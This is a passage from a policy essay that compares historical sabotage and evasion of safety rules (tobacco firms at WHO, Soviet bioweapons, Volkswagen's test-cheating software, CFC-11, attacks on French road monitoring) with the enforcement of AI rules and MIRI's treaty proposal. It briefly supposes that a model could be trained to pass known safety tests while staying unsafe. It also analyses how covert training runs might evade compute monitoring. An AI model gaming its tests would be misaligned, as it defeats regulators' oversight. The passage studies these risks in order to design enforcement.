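Much of what followed was lobbying. Company representatives told delegates from poor countries that tobacco mattered to their economies and that smoking was a concern for rich countries. The companies also funded and directed an association that claimed to represent tobacco farmers. In 1992 they celebrated a resolution by WHO's governing assembly that led to a new UN office on tobacco, where they expected economic arguments to count for more. The office closed before it achieved much. The delegates still made their own decisions and WHO could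 answer the arguments, so this lobbying fails the fourth test for sabotage, even where the companies hid their role.

According to a WHO committee, some people held positions at WHO while tobacco companies paid them. One was a temporary adviser to a committee that set standards on pesticide safety. Another, the American lawyer Paul Dietrich, joined a committee of WHO's regional office for the Americas in 1990 and billed British American Tobacco (BAT) a monthly fee for at least part of his time there. According to a 1991 BAT document, he persuaded the office to drop tobacco from its priorities for the year. Dietrich denied that the industry paid for any of this work, and an official at the regional office denied that he had any influence over tobacco policy. People at BAT had a reason to exaggerate what an expensive consultant had achieved, so the document is better evidence of the company's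 aims than of Dietrich's influence.

The companies also tried to influence research. In the 1990s, WHO's cancer agency was studying whether secondhand smoke causes lung cancer. The companies spent millions of dollars trying to stop the study or change its results, and sent scientists to talk to the researchers without revealing who was paying them. After the results came out in 1998, the companies misrepresented them so effectively that the committee thought the public was still being misled two years later.

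Secretly paying people inside a programme to turn it away from its purpose meets all four tests for sabotage. The evidence of intent is unusually good because the companies wrote down their plans beforehand. One master plan called for the company to "contain, neutralize, [and] reorient" WHO's tobacco work. However, WHO had no binding rule on tobacco at the time, only a programme of research and advice, so the companies could only delay future rules.

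WHO was also investigating its own opponents, the tobacco companies, and they disputed its findings. Swissinfo's *WHO takes on tobacco firms in battle against smoking* quotes David Davies, a Philip Morris vice-president, who said the documents did not show that his company had obstructed WHO, though it had probably been "too aggressive". NNBW's *U.N. study denounces tobacco industry campaign against smoking curbs* reports that BAT also denied the accusations. The committee found that some schemes were never carried out, and it couldn't tell whether others were. Before a 1992 conference on smoking in Buenos Aires, for example, industry planners proposed to train journalists to take over its press conferences and to arrange a football match for the day former US President Jimmy Carter arrived. The committee found little evidence of how much of this took place.

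The campaign stayed largely hidden for about twenty years, but it did not prevent a treaty. WHO released the findings as it prepared for formal negotiations that October, according to CorpWatch's *Cigarette Firms Tried to Foil WHO, Say Investigators*. Governments adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in 2003, and it took effect in 2005. One article requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's interests, so negotiators had evidently learned from the documents. The delay may still have done serious damage. The committee was convinced that the campaign had caused significant harm but thought the number of lives lost might never be known.

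### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and signed it in 1972. The convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Soviet leaders then greatly expanded their programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

The secret Soviet biological weapons programme was enormous. In his memoir *Biohazard*, Ken Alibek, a former senior Biopreparat official, describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* gives a figure of 50,000 staff at 52 facilities. Most of these people knew only part of the secret. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership made its main decisions, which is also why historians still know little about the leadership's motives.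 Some former participants have said that Soviet leaders assumed the Americans were cheating too.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to check whether states were complying. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the Americans could not prove otherwise.

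The programme stayed secret until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The American and British governments protested privately in May 1990. Biopreparat helped to draft the Soviet reply, and Alibek took it to Victor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. According to a presentation by CISSM (2013), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, Karpov told Alibek that he knew who Alibek was and what he did, and that "none of what is written here is true". President Boris Yeltsin told Western leaders about the programme in January 1992, twenty years after the signing, and issued a decree banning it, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

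Yeltsin's decree may not have ended the work. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, dates its end to the 1990s at the earliest. Russia denies having a biological weapons programme today, but Western officials remain doubtful, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*. Their doubts are hard to settle because pharmaceutical laboratories have much of the same equipment and expertise as weapons laboratories.

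The Soviet Union evaded the Biological Weapons Convention rather than trying to destroy it, because a state that arms in secret gains most if its rivals keep their promise to disarm. The convention survived, and nearly every state now belongs to it, but for two decades it failed to restrain the Soviet Union, which had helped write it. Negotiators later spent years on a plan for inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, and the convention still has no inspections. An international cap on AI training that relied on governments' promises would be open to the same kind of cheating, which is why most proposals for one include inspectors.

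### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Before selling a model in the United States, a carmaker must run its own standard emissions tests and send the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), along with a description of every device that affects the car's pollution controls. The EPA then decides whether to certify the model.

Volkswagen abused this arrangement for nine years. In 2006 its engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market, where strict new limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, were about to apply. Their supervisors realised that they could not meet the limits with a car that enough customers would want, so they chose to install software that recognised an official test and turned up the pollution controls during it. On the road, the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the legal limit. Volkswagen admitted these facts in a statement agreed with the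 Justice Department in January 2017.

Some employees objected from the start. In autumn 2006 a group of engineers took their concerns to the head of engine development, who told them to continue and, in effect, not to get caught. Others raised concerns years later, when the company wanted to refine the software, but another supervisor overruled them. The statement describes six supervisors who took part, along with an unstated number of engineers and employees of an outside company. Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi sold about 585,000 of these cars in the United States between 2009 and 2015.

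The scheme began to fail when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on the road. The two Volkswagens among them emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014. California's air regulator spent more than a year asking the company for an explanation, and Volkswagen's staff gave false ones. The regulators eventually threatened not to certify the next year's models. On August 19, 2015, an employee disobeyed his supervisors and told a California official the truth about some of the cars. Over the next two weeks, as the company prepared a formal admission, employees destroyed documents after an in-house lawyer made remarks that several of them took as a hint to do so. The EPA made the fraud public on September 18.

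A suspicious regulator can do little with only the company's word, as happened with Audi's larger engines. In January 2015, California refused to approve cars with these engines until Audi confirmed that the engines did not have the same problem. Audi employees told the regulator on March 24 that they did not, and it approved the cars the next day. In November, the EPA announced that these engines also contained illegal software, which Volkswagen at first denied.

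Volkswagen wanted to sell cars. It had no reason to want other manufacturers to escape the limits too, since that would have given it more competition, so it was evading the rule rather than sabotaging it. The public supported the rule, and Volkswagen had relied on that support by advertising the cars as "clean diesel".

The rule became stronger after the Volkswagen case. The company agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, prosecutors indicted six executives and employees, and an outside monitor was to oversee the company, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The penalties came to about $7,300 per car, not counting the much larger cost of buying back cars and compensating owners. The EPA said it would add tests that manufacturers could not predict, and the European Union began requiring road tests in 2017.

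The Volkswagen case most closely resembles AI, because California's frontier AI law also depends on what companies report about their own tests, and a model, like a car, can behave differently when tested. A developer that wanted to mislead the state could train a model to do well on known safety tests without making it safe for customers. Volkswagen's engineers complained to their superiors for years, but apparently none went to the regulator until 2015. California's protection for AI employees who report dangers is meant for people in that position, but it helps only if they use it.

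### The return of CFC-11

Manufacturers once widely used the gas CFC-11 to make insulating foam. It destroys the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, countries agreed to end production by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006.

Scientists could check compliance with the treaty by measuring the air, an advantage that the Biological Weapons Convention lacked. Suppose the atmosphere destroys 100 tonnes of a gas each year and people release 60, so the total in the air falls by 40 tonnes a year. If it starts to fall by only 20 tonnes a year, people must be releasing 80, unless the atmosphere has begun to destroy the gas more slowly.

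Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, applied this reasoning to measurements from remote stations around the world. The concentration of CFC-11 fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, but then the decline slowed by about half. By the simplest calculation, emissions had risen from about 54,000 to 67,000 tonnes a year, an increase of 13,000 tonnes with a margin of error of 5,000.

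They then tested other explanations. A change in the atmosphere alone should not have widened the gap in concentration between the two hemispheres, but the gap grew by about 50 per cent, which pointed to a new source in the north. After 2012, CFC-11 levels at an observatory in Hawaii began to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia. Detailed simulations suggested that changes in air circulation might explain up to half of the apparent increase. Old foam also leaks CFC-11, but the leakage rate would have had to double in fifteen years. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again without reporting it.

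In July 2018 the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency reported that eighteen companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted to using CFC-11 in foam, mainly because it was cheaper than the legal substitutes. The *New York Times* found similar evidence. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace a large part of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mostly to Shandong and Hebei provinces. Nobody has published a full count of the producers or shown that they coordinated beyond ordinary buying and selling.

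China closed some illegal factories and announced stricter inspections, and CFC-11 emissions fell quickly. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) measured the global change in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*. Emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes a year, to about 52,000, based on figures in Axios' *Abrupt turnaround* (2021). That was roughly the average for 2008 to 2012. About 60 per cent of the fall probably came from eastern China, according to Scimex's *Global CFC-11 emissions in decline*.

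The scientists may deserve only part of the credit for the improvement. Montzka told Inside Climate News, in *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*, that they had "raised a red flag" and that big changes followed. But Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, date the fall in production to 2017 and 2018. The first study appeared in May 2018, so production may have begun to fall before anyone outside China had raised the alarm. Park and colleagues say only that reporting and the response in China had "perhaps" helped.

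They also estimate that eastern China was left with up to 112,000 extra tonnes of CFC-11, equal to about two years of global emissions. Most of it is in new foam and will leak out over decades. They still think the world has probably avoided a substantial delay in the recovery of the ozone layer. The treaty survived largely intact. The violation stayed hidden for about five years, while the Soviet programme stayed hidden for seventeen, until a defector exposed it.

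The producers were evading the rule for money. They had no known objection to the treaty, and they profited from the ban because it had driven most of their competitors out of CFC-11. Scientists detected the emissions because a gas released in Shandong eventually mixes into air that they can sample anywhere. A secret AI training run leaves no comparable chemical trace. Large data centres are visible in satellite images and use a lot of electricity, but neither fact shows what the computers are doing.

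### French lorry-tax gantries and speed cameras

France planned to tax heavy lorries on about 15,000 kilometres of toll-free roads from January 2014. The *écotaxe* was an environmental tax rather than a safety rule, but it depended on monitoring equipment that anyone could reach. Satellite devices would record each lorry's journeys, and 173 gantries above the roads would detect lorries without a working device.

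The strongest resistance came from Brittany, where food companies were closing plants and people feared that higher transport costs would lead to more job losses. The region had already won a 50 per cent discount on the tax. Farmers, hauliers, employers and some trade unionists joined a movement called the *Bonnets rouges*, whose red caps recalled a Breton tax revolt of 1675. They attacked gantries openly, often in front of reporters. On October 26, 2013, hundreds of protesters fought police at a gantry in Pont-de-Buis, and one man lost a hand. Three days later Prime Minister Jean-Marc Ayrault suspended the tax across the country.

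The protesters had brought down only a few of the 173 gantries by then, and roughly a dozen by the end of the year. Ayrault could have had them repaired. His greater problem was political, because thousands of people were marching and local mayors and businesses supported the protesters. The government replaced the tax with a smaller one in 2014, but dropped that too in October, days before hauliers planned to block roads. According to the national audit court, the government paid nearly €1 billion to the contractor that had built the system and to its partners. It also raised duty on diesel to make up some of the lost revenue.

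Protesters did far more damage to France's speed cameras, yet the government kept them. In July 2018 it cut the speed limit on most two-way country roads from 90 to 80 kilometres an hour. Drivers began to damage more cameras that summer, and attacks rose sharply in November, when the *gilets jaunes* (yellow vests) began protesting against a planned rise in fuel tax. In January 2019 the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, said that people had attacked, disabled or destroyed almost 60 per cent of the cameras. France had about 3,200, so this was around 1,900.

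The government repaired or replaced the cameras and mounted many of the new ones on tall poles that were harder to reach. About 3,250 people died on the roads of mainland France in 2019, almost the same number as in 2018 and one of the lowest ever recorded. The broken cameras may still have done harm, because the lower speed limit could have offset any extra deaths. Police also still used mobile cameras.

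One reason for the different outcomes is that the cameras had been working since 2003. Annual road deaths had more than halved since 2002, partly because of the cameras, which also brought in hundreds of millions of euros a year. The lorry tax had not yet raised any money or reduced any traffic, so few people would notice if it disappeared. Public support alone doesn't explain the difference, since most people told pollsters in late 2018 that they sympathised with the yellow vests.

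The demands of the two movements also differed. The *Bonnets rouges* united employers, hauliers and farmers behind the repeal of one tax, which a prime minister could suspend by announcement. The yellow vests had dozens of demands, and President Emmanuel Macron's government met the most urgent by cancelling the rise in fuel tax in December 2018. It also made a small concession on speed with a 2019 law that let local authorities restore the 90 km/h limit on some roads, so drivers who hated the lower limit could get some of what they wanted without getting rid of the cameras.

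Neither movement fits the definition of sabotage neatly. The red caps acted together and broke the law, but their attacks were closer to violent protest, because they mainly wanted the government to repeal the tax and removing a dozen gantries would not have made the tax unworkable. People who wrecked cameras often stopped them from working, but many acted alone or with a few friends, usually at night. An enforcement system can lose most of its equipment this way, without any conspiracy, if thousands of people separately decide to attack it.

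New York's RAISE Act resembles the lorry tax in that it is not yet in force and nobody has benefited from it. But the tax's opponents burned roadside equipment and blocked roads with lorries, and those tactics would not work here, because the Act uses no such equipment and covers only a few AI companies.

### What the cases have in common

The table compares the five cases and the speed cameras.

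| Case | Main motive | How long it stayed hidden | Outside measurement | Public support | What became of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco companies against WHO | Profit | About 20 years | None; lawsuits released the companies' papers | Little for the companies, which acted through others | Governments agreed a treaty in 2003 |
| Soviet biological weapons | Military advantage | 17 years, until a defection | None | The public did not know | The convention survived, still without inspections |
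| Volkswagen | Sales | 9 years | Road tests, from 2014 | Little | Regulators kept the limits and improved the tests |
| CFC-11 | Cheaper foam | About 5 years | Continuous air measurements | Little | The ban survived and emissions fell |
| French lorry tax | Cost and regional jobs | Never hidden | Not needed | Strong in Brittany | The government abandoned the tax |
| French speed cameras | Anger at speed limits, fines and taxes | The damage was visible, the culprits mostly unknown | Not needed | Wide sympathy for the yellow vests | The government replaced the cameras |

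The rules that people secretly attacked or evaded all survived, but this is weak evidence that rules can withstand an attempt to destroy them. Volkswagen, the Soviet Union and the foam makers did not want the rules to disappear, and some benefited when others obeyed. Their cases are better evidence of how much damage cheating can do before someone stops it.

Outside measurement seems to have made the most difference to how long violations lasted. The violation that scientists could measure from abroad lasted about five years, while the weapons programme that nobody could inspect lasted more than three times as long. These two regimes differ in many other ways, so Volkswagen is a better comparison, because only the testing method changed. The company deceived regulators for eight years while they relied on laboratory tests, but it kept up the deception for only about eighteen months after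 learning of the first road tests. Those tests produced a result that Volkswagen could not explain, and regulators could withhold certificates until it did. The tests did not reveal the software that Volkswagen used to cheat.

Lawsuits and insiders exposed conduct that no measurement could have detected, such as a consultant at a WHO office also billing British American Tobacco. Similarly, outsiders can test an AI model's behaviour, but only documents or witnesses will show that executives agreed to mislead a regulator.

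Public support had its clearest effect in Brittany, where the red cap protesters could act openly because so many of their neighbours agreed with them. The regime they opposed was the only one that collapsed. Companies with little public sympathy hid what they were doing or worked through front organisations, which made them vulnerable to exposure.

One failure among six schemes is too little evidence to explain why the lorry tax failed, because anything unusual about it will look like a cause. It was the only tax, the only scheme that had not started and the only one run by a private contractor. If the failure had struck one of the six at random, there would have been a one in six chance of it being the lorry tax, and all of these features would still have seemed to explain it. The speed cameras are slightly more informative, because they survived open attacks that had public sympathy, so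 such attacks do not always succeed. But we can't tell which of the other differences saved the cameras.

### The cases nobody knows about

A larger problem is that the list cannot include sabotage that nobody discovered. It also omits the many rules that met only ordinary complaints, because researchers have little reason to study rules that nobody attacked.

We can't work out how often saboteurs attack safety rules from known cases, because historians can only write about the attacks that were discovered. If investigators have discovered attacks on five out of a hundred safety regimes, a historian will list the same five whether the true rate of sabotage is 5, 20 or 80 per cent.

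Leaving out undiscovered attacks makes sabotage look rarer than it is, while leaving out peaceful regimes makes it look more common. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

The table also can't show how often hidden schemes are exposed, because it includes only those that were. It may understate how long they stay hidden, too. The schemes in the table lasted between five and about twenty years before exposure, but one that began in 1990 and is still secret would have lasted longer than any of them.

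The known cases are also an uneven sample of successes and failures. A saboteur who destroyed a regulatory regime early might leave no agency to investigate him and no one with a reason to keep the records. Historians would find even less evidence if officials abandoned a planned rule because they privately feared sabotage.

In several of these cases, investigators seem to have found only part of what happened. The WHO committee called its search limited, could not find several crucial attachments to the Boca Raton plan, and had few papers from after the mid-1990s. It found no similar master plan for later years, but could not tell whether the companies had stopped making them. The following March, WHO alleged that the industry had also used a scientific institute to undermine its work, according to BMJ's *WHO says tobacco industry “used” institute to undermine its policies* (2001). The Conversation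 (2019) pointed out that illegal CFC-11 emissions could take longer to trace in some regions because of gaps in the global measuring network. Evidence about AI has a similar limitation, since the study by Birhane and colleagues could find only interference that journalists had reported.

Historians could reduce the problem by choosing which regimes to study before they know how each one fared. For instance, they might take every environmental treaty from the 1980s and look equally hard for sabotage in each. This would include the regimes that nobody tried to sabotage, but it would still miss attacks that left no evidence.

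Regulators can do better by inspecting at random. If inspectors choose 200 factories at random and find cheating at four, they can estimate that about 2 per cent of all factories cheat, including those nobody suspected. But the estimate covers only cheating that the inspection can detect. If the EPA had picked 200 of Volkswagen's diesel cars at random in 2010 and put them through its standard test, the cars would have passed.

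## How many people would it take to defeat an AI safety regime?

The number depends on the rule. A duty to report safety incidents can still work despite a good deal of cheating. If twenty developers must report and two of them hide everything, officials still learn what went wrong at the other eighteen and can warn the whole industry. The regime may lose more than a tenth of its value, because the most careless developers have the most to hide, but much of that value remains.

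A ban on building a system that could cause a catastrophe is more fragile. If nineteen developers obey and the twentieth builds the system, the nineteen have at best delayed the catastrophe.

### Weakest links

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this kind of problem in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). He imagined a low, circular island where each citizen builds the sea wall along his own piece of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch of wall, so one lazy citizen can flood everybody, however high the others build.

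Hirshleifer's conclusion was fairly hopeful. When contributions simply add up, as with donations to a lighthouse, people are tempted to leave the work to their neighbours. Nobody on the island can do that, because the neighbours' walls don't make up for a gap in his own, and the flood will reach him too. This reasoning doesn't apply to an AI developer who is convinced that his system is safe, because he doesn't expect to be harmed and may expect to become very rich.

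A ban on dangerous AI is a weakest-link regime if one forbidden system can cause the catastrophe and nobody can contain it afterwards. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task), believes both conditions hold and argues that a single reckless project could cancel out the restraint of every country that had stopped. Jeremy Howard and others who expect defenders to have tools as powerful as the attackers' would dispute the second condition. If they are right, a ban that stops nineteen out of twenty projects prevents most of the harm, and each violation weakens it only a little.

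### Who would break a ban?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), used the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. He asked what would have happened if physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb from household materials. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, a world of eight billion would contain eight thousand such people.

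People who mean well may be a bigger problem for an AI ban. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg considered groups in which any member can take an action alone and each must judge whether it would do good. Members can misjudge this, and the action goes ahead if even one of them sufficiently overestimates the good it would do.

Suppose that releasing a certain model would be harmful, with a value of −1, and that each developer's estimate of this value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. (These numbers are invented.) A single developer would wrongly think the release beneficial about 16 per cent of the time. If developers judge independently, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is 58 per cent with five developers and 97 per cent with twenty. None of them is malicious, but the most optimistic developer decides for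 everyone.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should defer to the group, for instance by following a majority vote. A treaty would make deference compulsory, but the person it is most important to restrain is the one who is surest that the treaty is a mistake.

### The chance of at least one defector

Suppose that n people are capable of breaking a ban, and that each has a probability p of doing so while the ban lasts. Each person obeys with probability 1 − p. If they decide independently, the probability that all of them obey is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one defector is:

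1 − (1 − p)^n

With 10,000 capable people and p = 0.0001, or one in 10,000, the result is about 63 per cent. Both inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured p. If p were ten times smaller, the result would fall below 10 per cent.

The evidence about n is better. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated the size of several groups of experts, including about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies. They reached this figure by adding up the contributors that six developers had credited on recent models (2,708) and then allowing for companies that publish no such list. They also cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with a very large budget. The table applies the same illustrative p to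 each group.

| Group able to break the ban | Estimated size | Chance of at least one defector if p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| People Luan would trust with a frontier model | Under 150 | Under 1.5% |
| Technical staff of leading AI companies | About 5,000 | 39% |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | About 70,000 | 99.9% |

The same ban looks safe in the first row and hopeless in the last, so a great deal depends on how much skill a violation takes. The formula also gives the chance that someone attempts a violation, and most attempts might fail. If only one in ten succeeded, the 63 per cent chance of a defector among 10,000 people would become a 10 per cent chance of a successful defector.

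Defections are probably not independent. AI researchers work for the same few companies, read the same news and know one another. A war or a scientific breakthrough could tempt thousands of them at once, and one person's defection could encourage others. For example, there might be a 1 per cent chance of a crisis in which each of the 10,000 has a 1 per cent chance of defecting, and no chance of defection otherwise. The average p would still be one in 10,000, but the chance of at least one defector would drop from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. But a crisis would produce around a hundred defectors, which might overwhelm even a regime that could tolerate a few.

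The average can also understate the risk. If one person is certain to defect and the other 9,999 never would, p again averages one in 10,000, but the chance of a defector is 100 per cent. A regulator would learn more by finding out whether such a person exists than by improving the estimate of the average.

### The chance that someone talks

A large training run takes a team, and every extra member adds to the risk of exposure. If each of 50 members has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the project in any year, independently of the others, the chance that it stays secret for a year is 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent. The chance of exposure is about 39 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent within three years. For a team of five, the chance of exposure in a year is about 5 per cent. These inputs are illustrative too.

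Teams are also hard to assemble. If 10,000 people each have one chance in 10,000 of being willing to break the ban, there will be one willing person on average, and the chance that fifty would be willing independently is practically zero. Somebody would have to recruit the rest, and anyone who refuses may report the attempt. A company or a government can assemble a team much more easily, because it already employs the people and can tell them that the work is legal or patriotic. So for violations that need a team, it makes more sense to count organisations than individuals. If twenty organisations could do it and each had a 2 per cent chance of trying, again using invented numbers, the chance that at least one would try is 33 per cent.

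The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that 1 per cent a year is far too high for a secret state project. If it had about 50,000 staff and stayed hidden for 17 years until a defector exposed it, that is one exposure in 850,000 person-years. At that rate, a team of 50 would have less than a 0.01 per cent chance of exposure in a year. This calculation is crude, because the programme was not always that large and most of the staff knew only part of the secret. Unlike Soviet citizens, employees of a Californian company can easily leave the country and talk to foreign journalists, and state law protects them if they report dangers.

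### Chips and software

Anyone can copy software in seconds and send it abroad, leaving little physical trace, but training a frontier model also takes thousands of specialised chips, which are much easier to find. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief that gives the views of independent scientists rather than of the United Nations, lists the advantages of monitoring compute. Large-scale AI development needs compute, which takes up space in data centres. Authorities can count chips and withhold them, and a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones.

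Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. One H100 chip draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of these chips uses as much power as a small city, and its transmission lines are visible from space.

Small clusters would be harder to find. The next table shows how hard Scher and colleagues think it would be to find clusters of various sizes, and their figures for how long each would take to perform 10^24 operations. The last column multiplies those times by 100 to give the time for 10^26 operations, the level at which California's frontier law begins to apply.

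| Cluster size (in H100s) | How hard to find | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 4 months | 32 years |
| 16 | Likely to be difficult | 2 years | 200 years |

To train a model in less than a year at the size covered by California's law, someone would need a cluster that intelligence agencies could probably find. A model a hundred times smaller would not require one. How well a compute cap can work therefore depends on how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, which nobody knows.

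Inspectors might eventually rely on monitoring devices built into a data centre's chips to learn what it is being used for, but the UN board reports that experts disagree about whether these could work between rival states. The most optimistic thought that getting them into mass production would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

### The agreement that MIRI proposes

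MIRI was founded in 2000 and worked mainly on technical research until 2023, when it began to shift towards policy, according to its report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a complete treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while researchers look for a way to make it safe. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and other countries would join or face growing pressure.

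The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Some models had already exceeded that limit by 2025, including China's DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10^24. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

The treaty would require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Authorities would start with the largest clusters, aiming to monitor those above 10,000 chips on the first day and those above 100 by day 100. They would need about two years to find the rest. The treaty would also ban research into more efficient training methods and protect people who report violations, offering them asylum if necessary. The coalition could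 respond to a violation with sanctions, then with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by destroying data centres.

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low, because they don't think that models trained with 10^24 operations are dangerous with current methods. Someone who secretly exceeded the limit by a small amount would break the treaty without necessarily endangering anyone, so a first violation need not be fatal even if the ban is a weakest-link regime.

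People could also break the ban by training one model on many small groups of machines in different places, connected over the internet. Howard predicted that gamers could do something similar with their home computers. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concludes that nobody could realistically keep such a project secret. Its author used published experiments to simulate distributed training at sizes nobody has yet attempted, and MIRI then tightened the treaty's definition of a monitored cluster. MIRI estimates that the new definition nearly doubles the cost of a secret project and forces it to use five times as many sites.

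MIRI expects such a project to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. It thinks at least one technician would report the project, most of the necessary chips would already be registered, and inspectors who found one site could trace others. The number of technicians is the strongest part of this argument. If each of 10,000 technicians had only a one in 10,000 chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would be 63 per cent. The same calculation made a defector likely among 10,000 experts, so large numbers help the enforcers as well as the violators.

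The claim is convincing for a company or a group of volunteers, but less so for a government. At the rate suggested by the Soviet programme, a project with 10,000 technicians would have only about a 1 per cent chance of being exposed in a year. MIRI's simulation also extrapolates from small experiments to a much larger scale, where the results could differ.

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk given before the treaty was finished, Scher (2025) worried that the United States and China might each set aside some chips and a few leading scientists before monitoring began. He thought it was feasible to find the large data centres, but was unsure about the small ones. An estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, which shows that a government can lose track of a great many chips.

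The draft treaty also gives very few people the power to obstruct it. Every member of its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, must agree to a challenge inspection, which lets inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours. The president of either country could therefore block an inspection of that country's data centres without breaking the treaty. The other government would still have its spies and satellites, and would take the refusal into account.

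### Researchers abroad and officials at home

One common objection is that researchers would move to a country outside the agreement. MIRI accepts that this would be serious. Few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful could greatly help a country that had not joined.

MIRI argues mainly that researchers who moved to countries outside the coalition would find few chips there. The coalition would include the countries that design and make nearly all advanced chips, and chips already elsewhere would wear out or become obsolete. The treaty would also forbid citizens of member states from assisting banned research anywhere, so a researcher who moved would risk arrest. Other researchers would receive funding for safer work, much as a centre set up in 1994 funded former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research.

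The shortage of chips should hinder someone who emigrates to train a huge model more than someone who emigrates to invent a more efficient training method. Inventing a method takes fewer chips, and others could use the results anywhere. MIRI concedes that research outside the coalition could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, though it thinks a country with little compute would need many years to do this.

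Restricting researchers' movements also raises a moral problem. Scher compares such restrictions with the measures governments take to stop intelligence officers and soldiers from defecting. But intelligence officers know about those measures when they take the job, whereas AI researchers chose an open academic field and would lose their freedom to travel because of a later law.

A second objection is that local officials may protect the companies they are supposed to police. Chinese local leaders gain promotion partly through economic growth and investment, and a successful AI company brings both. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. Their behaviour changed after the central government sent in its own inspectors. An American governor would feel some of the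 same temptation to protect a large data centre in a poor county.

Such protection reduces the number of people needed to hide a violation, because a few officials can keep reports from hundreds of honest employees from having any effect. A technician who reports a secret project to the local authority may be telling an accomplice. The MIRI draft addresses this fairly well at large data centres, where foreign inspectors would be present, and it lets whistleblowers go directly to an international body. It is weaker at small clusters, because it relies on national and local authorities to find most of them.

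### When fewer chips are enough

Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with fewer operations, but every estimate so far assumes that the compute needed for a dangerous model stays the same. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it falls a hundredfold in log 100 ÷ log r years, which is about 4.2 years if r is 3 and 1.7 years if r is 16.

MIRI uses the figure of a threefold fall in required compute each year, which comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by Anson Ho and colleagues. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites their result as a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Across that interval, a hundredfold fall would take from 2.5 to 7.9 years.

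More recent work has widened the range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. Its direct estimates of the yearly fall in compute ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but the researchers called them quite unreliable.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Basis | Time for a hundredfold fall |
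|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Lowest direct estimate by Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | Rate that MIRI uses | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | Median direct estimate by Ho and colleagues (2025) | 2 years |
| 16 times | Illustration of a faster rate | 1.7 years |
| 400 times | Highest direct estimate by Ho and colleagues (2025) | 9 months |

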